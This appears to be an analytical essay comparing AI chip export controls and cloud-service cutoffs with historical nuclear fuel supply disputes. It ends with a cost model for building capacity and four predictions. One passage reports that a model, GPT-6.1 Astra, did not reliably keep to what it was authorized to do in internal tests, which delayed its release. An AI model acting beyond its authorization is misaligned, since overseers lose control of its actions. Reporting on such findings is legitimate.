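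Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license. BIS thinks too many chips sent to these countries end up with Chinese or other restricted buyers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The license requirement excludes users with American headquarters, subject to reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

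Malaysia has faced three sets of rules in less than two years. In January 2025 it was due to have a quota, in May it no longer faced one, and in November 2026 its own companies needed licenses. None of these changes broke a contract with Malaysia. But a Malaysian company planning a data center in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have taken BIS's criticism of second-tier status to mean that such limits would not return.

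The UAE's position is less clear. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it as subject to a new license requirement, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Other law firms list only the five countries as newly subject to the requirement. The exception probably protects the companies in the Gulf deals, if Washington keeps them on the approved list.

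The second main change affects data centers everywhere. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule measures this in total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The threshold is 12 million TPP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

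12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Operators cannot avoid this by splitting the work across sites, because linked data centers count as one. Computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers is exempt.

Exporters also have to find out who a data center's customers are. According to Holland & Knight, if the operator cannot or will not say, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a restricted use. An operator may find it easier to turn away a customer with Chinese connections than to risk its own supply of chips, even where BIS might have granted a license.

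The rule also requires a foreign data center to get authorization for chips it has already installed if it later starts providing restricted access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Legal 500 advised operators to work out within 90 days whether their existing business needed authorization. WilmerHale noted that shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end every contract with a Chinese customer. But an operator who signed such a contract lawfully may have to get a license or break the contract.

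BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale, the agency had also supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to have that power. A company could use both facts to challenge the rule in court. Operators who had relied on the earlier advice have the best complaint in this episode, although official guidance about what the law says is a weaker assurance than a promise never to change it.

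An older restriction on chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent has caused a related argument. In the new rule's introduction, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says this restriction "has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. According to BIS, it also covers chips bought on the company's behalf and data centers where the company uses more than half the computing power. BIS advised companies that had read the restriction more narrowly to report their own violations, so they are at risk for past transactions as well as future ones.

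Some friendly countries also lost access. Chip factories now generally need a license to deliver certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them is approved or authorized. Designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so those without prior approval could have trouble getting chips they designed themselves. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for these companies.

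### When companies cut off customers

Companies have interrupted service because of sanctions, competition and safety. In the two best-known cases, Microsoft was the supplier and the services were email and office software, but Microsoft also rents out AI capacity and could suspend it in the same way.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts on 22 July. Nayara said it had paid for its licenses in full, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It petitioned the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored service on 30 July, and the case ended without a ruling on who was right.

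Nayara is the strongest example of a broken promise among the company cases, because it had paid for the service and was using it when Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft could still have had a defense if the contract let it suspend a customer under sanctions. European sanctions led an American company to stop serving an Indian one, so a cutoff can result from the actions of a government that is neither the buyer's nor the supplier's.

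Accounts of the International Criminal Court case differ on both what happened and who was to blame. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, but said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court.

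On 30 April, two weeks before that report, Microsoft promised to take legal action against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. Sanctions on one official are not such an order, so by Microsoft's account it kept its promise. The court was apparently not reassured, and in the autumn of 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

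Competition led to a dispute over hosted models in 2026. Cursor makes a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which also develops the rival Grok models, bought Cursor, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Cursor had much more time than Nayara and could offer its users other models in the meantime. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on its contract with Cursor, but giving notice before ending a service usually suggests that the supplier is trying to stay within its terms.

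Developers have also held back models because they thought them unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

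Neither decision withdrew a model the public was already using, so neither broke a promise of continued service. A business that had planned around the October release had to keep using an older model. It would have had a claim against OpenAI only if its contract had promised the new one.

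## What do the fuel cases predict for guaranteed compute access?

The fuel cases apply to compute access only where a promise could fail for the same reason. Congress could change the conditions of the Tarapur promise, and France controlled the plant that Iran partly owned. A buyer of chips or cloud services can ask who has similar power over its supply and how quickly they could use it.

### Later rules and slow licenses

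The United States needed an act of Congress to undo its 1963 promise to India. Most promises of compute are easier to undo, because they depend on an agency's rule or a license.

The United Arab Emirates has one of the best current arrangements. In July 2026 BIS published a final rule in the Federal Register that moved the country into a group of close US allies for export purposes and lets two Abu Dhabi companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a license until 6 April 2027. To keep that status they must become US companies, but the rule does not define what that involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The deadline is also slightly unclear. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* counts 270 days from the rule's effective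 date to reach 6 April, while Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes the text as giving the companies until 10 April. Saudi Arabia has a weaker arrangement, because BIS can revoke the license held by its company Humain for a particular product or user.

The fuel promise to India was stronger on paper. It ran for thirty years, and the 1978 law allowed up to two years before its main new condition took effect, whereas the chip rule of November 2026 took effect in four days. Compute promises will therefore probably change more often than fuel promises did, and with less warning.

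According to *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, Representative Brian Mast has introduced a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China. If the bill became law, Chinese buyers would face public fights over individual sales, as India did in 1980.

Much of the damage at Tarapur came from delay, which nobody had to defend as a decision. A shipment of 7.6 tonnes was due in September 1977 and had not left by March 1978. In the Lok Sabha's *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1978), Prime Minister Desai reported that the NRC had twice failed to decide that month because two of its members were absent.

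When each shipment needs approval, a government can stop the supply by not acting on applications, and chip exports have been held up this way too. During a security review in 2024, the US government delayed or left unanswered applications from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras to sell to the Gulf, according to Shilov's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*.

With hosted models, by contrast, the customer stays connected until someone cuts off access, so a government that wants to stop the service has to issue an order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US directive to suspend access to its two newest models for every foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic thought the problem was minor but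 complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The interruption lasted 19 days. Tarapur's operators would hardly have noticed a gap of that length, but a business that had built the model into its products had no time to prepare. Future interruptions will probably come through slow licensing for chips and sudden orders for hosted models.

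### Shares in the supplier, and new owners of the buyer

Iran's 10% stake in Eurodif brought it dividends but gave it no way to get uranium out of France. Gulf investors are now buying stakes in American AI companies. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic in February 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the level at which the company would have to disclose the stake.

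These shares probably give the Gulf funds an even weaker claim to supply than Iran's shares gave Iran. Iran had a right to buy a tenth of the output, but there is no sign that the Gulf funds have a similar right to computing power. The June directive came after the February round and covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic mentioned no exception for investors.

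Core42 has gone further and is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. Core42 controls the machines there in normal times, but the site is under American law, as Eurodif's plant was under French law, so Core42 could not rely on it in a dispute with Washington. Investments like these are a way to profit from AI, but judging by the fuel cases, they won't keep the supply going if the host government wants to stop it.

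A change of government in the buyer's country affected both fuel deals. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its own purchases. In India, Tarapur lost the vote of the NRC's chairman when Desai left office, because the chairman had trusted Desai but did not trust his successor. So a new government can abandon the deal or give the supplier a reason to doubt the buyer's promises.

For compute, a change in who controls the customer more often comes through a takeover. The November 2026 rule depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent is, so a company could lose access because a Chinese group bought it, even if its managers and work stayed the same. OpenAI also decided to end Cursor's access after Cursor changed owners. A guarantee given to a company will probably last only as long as its owner stays the same, and a guarantee to a state may depend on who governs it.

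### Exclusive buyers and substitute suppliers

India had agreed to run Tarapur only on American fuel, which made the delays much worse. In the 1978 debate, a member, G. M. Banatwalla, asked whether India had sought permission to buy elsewhere if American deliveries were late. Desai answered that India was bound "as long as they do not say they cannot supply it". India would therefore have been free to look for another seller if the United States had refused to supply the fuel, but not while deliveries were only delayed.

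Gulf buyers have made similar promises. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, G42 agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei and told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment, and Humain has publicly pledged not to buy from Huawei. Both can still choose among American companies, but that does not protect them from Washington, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia's. They also got less for their promises than India, which was promised enough fuel to meet all of Tarapur's needs under the 1963 agreement, while G42 and Humain first received approval for a fixed number of chips.

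A slow answer would therefore hurt these buyers more than a quick refusal, because buying Chinese chips while they wait would put their pending applications at risk. They could ask for the clause Banatwalla had in mind, which would let them buy elsewhere if Washington had not answered within, say, 90 days.

France replaced the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier about two years after Washington said it would send no more fuel. Washington helped arrange this because it wanted to keep its controls over the used fuel in India. It has no similar reason to help a buyer obtain Chinese chips, so a compute buyer should expect it to obstruct a substitute supplier from a rival country.

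Finding another hosted model is much easier. In June 2026, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch immediately to Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not cover. But they could not count on a rival American company for an equally new one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Having a second supplier under the same government helps if one goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but it offers little protection against an export order.

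The fuel cases suggest that buyers will replace everyday AI services in days or weeks, far faster than India replaced its uranium. Chips for training the most advanced models will take longer to replace, because no rival's chips yet match Nvidia's for that purpose.

### What the buyer can threaten

India's best protection was the fuel it already had, from which it could threaten to separate more than a ton of plutonium. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so the threat did not weaken with time. Iran's $1 billion weakened its position, because once France had the money, Eurodif could ask French courts to freeze the repayment.

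The UAE has pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. The pledge gives it some influence while the money is unspent, but American courts and sanctions can reach the money once it is invested there.

Hosting American data centers is a better source of leverage. The July rule gave eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, license-free status for their projects in the UAE. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar in November 2026, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers there. Qatar is in the position of France, which hosted the Eurodif plant, and the American owners are in the position of Iran, which held a stake in it.

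Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. He found a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine, even though Democratic lawmakers had promised to investigate the chip approvals if they won Congress. He may be right, but the hosts' leverage will fade unless new chips keep arriving. A host that seized a data center would get aging hardware, and Washington could stop the next delivery. Countries hosting a lot of American capacity can be expected to get better terms than similar buyers without it, for as long as American companies need the sites.

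### How long does a buffer last?

The two shipments that India wanted in 1980 came to 39.7 tonnes of uranium. Desai had told parliament that Tarapur imported 17 to 21 tonnes a year, so they would have lasted:

39.7 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.9 years

39.7 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.3 years

This fits Commissioner Gilinsky's estimate, filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order, that the shipments would keep Tarapur running for about two more years. But the commission's staff warned that their schedule for using the fuel might leave too little margin if something went badly wrong, such as a high rate of fuel leaks.

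A cloud customer's notice period serves as its buffer against a cutoff. Cursor was due to get 76 days' notice, while Nayara and the users of Fable 5 got none. A longer notice period is worth paying for, but it helps only if the supplier is free to honor it. The June directive took effect immediately, regardless of what Anthropic's contracts said about notice.

Chips that the buyer owns keep working after a cutoff, but a company that trains leading models soon needs more of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates by a research organization, puts the growth in computing used to train frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. If a buyer's stock is fixed while the frontier grows at those rates, its relative size falls as follows:

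| Growth of frontier training compute | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 1/4 (25%) | 1/16 (6%) |
| 5 times a year | 1/5 (20%) | 1/25 (4%) |
| 6 times a year | 1/6 (17%) | 1/36 (3%) |

These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because some of the growth comes from longer training runs, and the owner of old chips can train for longer too. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Without that growth, the annual increase is about 3.6 times (5 ÷ 1.4), and the fixed stock falls to 28% after one year and 8% after two. Developers may stop extending their runs around 2027, since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Overall growth could then slow unless they add chips faster.

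Buying a bigger stock of compute in advance is an expensive solution. If frontier capacity grows fivefold a year, a buyer would need 25 times today's frontier capacity to match the frontier in two years. The buyer would also overpay, because the performance a dollar buys has been rising by 49% a year. At that rate, the same money would buy about 2.2 times as much two years later. Uranium does not have this problem, because a reactor needs roughly the same amount every year and stored fuel does not become uncompetitive.

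### When should a buyer build its own capacity?

A simple rule is to build when the chance of a cutoff, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the extra cost of building:

p × L > C

All three have to cover the same period. L should include only the loss that building would prevent, and this makes a large difference for some buyers.

Suppose a national health service rents computing power from a foreign company. For illustration, assume a 20% chance of a cutoff over five years, a $500 million loss if it happens, and an extra cost of $80 million for the service to build and run its own capacity. The expected loss from a cutoff is $100 million (20% × $500 million), so building is worthwhile. If the chance of a cutoff is below 16% (80 ÷ 500), building costs more than the expected loss.

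But the service has cheaper options. It could keep a small reserve of its own chips and an open-weight model for essential work, or pay a second supplier to stay ready.

| Choice (invented figures, in $ million) | Cost of protection | Chance of losing supply | Remaining loss | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign supplier | 0 | 20% | 500 | 100 |
| Own capacity | 80 | 0% | 0 | 80 |
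| One supplier and a small reserve | 15 | 20% | 200 | 55 |
| Two suppliers under different governments | 10 | 4% | 500 | 30 |
| Two suppliers under the same government | 10 | 20% | 500 | 110 |

The 4% is the chance of losing both suppliers if they fail independently, each with a 20% chance. The last row is for the case where every cutoff comes from a government order covering both companies, so the second supplier only adds cost. Most real cases are somewhere in between. Two governments may also adopt the same policy, as France and the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did before Tarapur lost its French fuel in 1993. With these figures, a second supplier is better than the reserve if the chance of losing both suppliers is below 9%.

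The reserve also weakens the case for building a full set of data centers. With the reserve in place, they would cost $80 million and prevent only another $40 million of expected loss. This is the main reason to consider a reserve before building anything larger.

A company that trains frontier models may gain little from building its own data center, even if a cutoff would cause it heavy losses, because the data center would still need new imported chips every year or two. If building reduced its loss in a cutoff from $500 million to only $350 million, and the chance of a cutoff were 20%, building would prevent an expected loss of 20% × $150 million, or $30 million. That does not justify spending $80 million.

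Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. India's stored fuel could have covered a gap that long, but a cloud customer that starts building after a cutoff has no replacement until the data center is finished. Domestic data centers may not be safe either. Attacks damaged two of Amazon's data-center zones in the UAE in March 2026, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there.

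The rule leaves out prestige, military uses and the wish to master a technology, which seem to have mattered more than fuel security when India and Iran decided to enrich uranium. A government may have similar reasons for building data centers at a cost the rule doesn't justify.

### Would an international body be more credible?

Several countries owned Eurodif, but French law governed it, so shared ownership gave Iran little protection once France objected. An international compute supplier would have the same weakness if it simply rented space in one country. To avoid this, it would need an agreement that stopped the host from entering its data centers or switching them off.

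Estonia set a small precedent in 2019, when it began keeping copies of its core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Emirati officials are interested in similar "digital embassies", but no Gulf state has one yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that it was "a big ask" for a country to accept sensitive work on its territory that it could not see. Hosts would probably be even more reluctant if the work included powerful AI models for many countries.

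Getting hardware would be a bigger problem for an international compute body than finding possible hosts. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with GPUs and the rest of the world has 52, according to research that Gomes cites. The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank outright, so no supplier can weaken the bank by refusing to sell it more. But a compute body would need a new export license, probably from the United States, each time it replaced its chips.

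If the body offered an American company's model, the US government could stop the service directly. An order like the one of June 2026 would cut off nearly all the body's members. The body could avoid this by running open-weight models on its own chips, although the best open-weight models are usually somewhat behind the leading closed ones.

Such a body may also be hard to create. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the major powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. In Boudreaux and colleagues' view, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons.

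An international body could still promise more credibly than a single state to keep existing open-weight models running for countries that have fallen out with their usual supplier. It would need to own its chips and keep them in at least two countries, under agreements that barred any host from interfering. It could not credibly promise access to frontier training compute, because the governments that control new chips could still refuse to supply them.

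### Can two failures predict anything?

Tarapur and Eurodif are famous because they went wrong, and shipments that arrived on time attract less attention, so these cases can't show how often supply promises are broken. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because Iran had cancelled its Eurodif orders long before France refused to supply it.

This objection is right about probabilities. In the first year of the 1978 law, the NRC considered more than a hundred major export applications and sent only one, for India, to the President. Most buyers of American fuel kept receiving it. The 20% in the example above is invented, and neither fuel case provides a basis for a better estimate.

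The wider record helps identify which buyers were at risk. Canada's 1977 embargo ended for customers that accepted its new terms. India lost its American supply because it would not accept full-scope safeguards, and Desai told parliament that he would let Tarapur close rather than sign the NPT to get fuel. Both disputes began over the conditions of supply, and the outcome depended on whether the buyer accepted them. For chips, the equivalent dispute is usually about China. A buyer with no Chinese customers or investors is therefore probably much safer than Tarapur and Eurodif would suggest, while one with many may be in more danger.

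Some of the same causes, such as unanswered license applications, appear in the compute record, but that record has its own bias because reporters cover sudden cutoffs and ignore years of normal service. One of the few available counts is for China, where HeadTopics reports that by May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that exporters had asked to sell, or about a quarter. This count is weak evidence of how Washington treats friendly countries, and the approved chips may not all have arrived. A proper estimate would need a list of all large compute contracts and licenses, including the uneventful ones.

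A buyer cannot get that estimate from the fuel cases, but it can use them to list what to check in its own agreement. The predictions below would show whether that list is useful.

### Four predictions

1. **Delay for chips, sudden orders for hosted models.** If Washington begins to doubt a friendly buyer before the end of 2029, it will leave chip applications unanswered for months before it refuses any, but it will cut off a hosted model within days. A prompt formal refusal of chips to a friendly country would count against this, as would a government order that gave users of a hosted model several months' notice.

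2. **Narrower access for at least one Gulf buyer.** By the end of 2029, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar will have less access to American chips than it had in late 2026, because of a new rule, an expired permission or a revoked license. The first test is what happens to G42 and Core42 in April 2027. The prediction fails if all three countries keep their access on terms at least as good, or if any loss comes only from a new act of Congress.

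3. **No protection for shareholders.** If the United States again orders an AI company to cut off foreign users, foreign investors in that company will lose access along with everyone else. An exemption that a customer received because it owned shares would count against this.

4. **No quick substitute for training chips.** A buyer outside China that loses access to American training chips will not replace most of that capacity from non-American suppliers within a year. A buyer that did so, and then trained a model close to the frontier on the new chips, would show that compute buyers depend on one country much less than Tarapur did.
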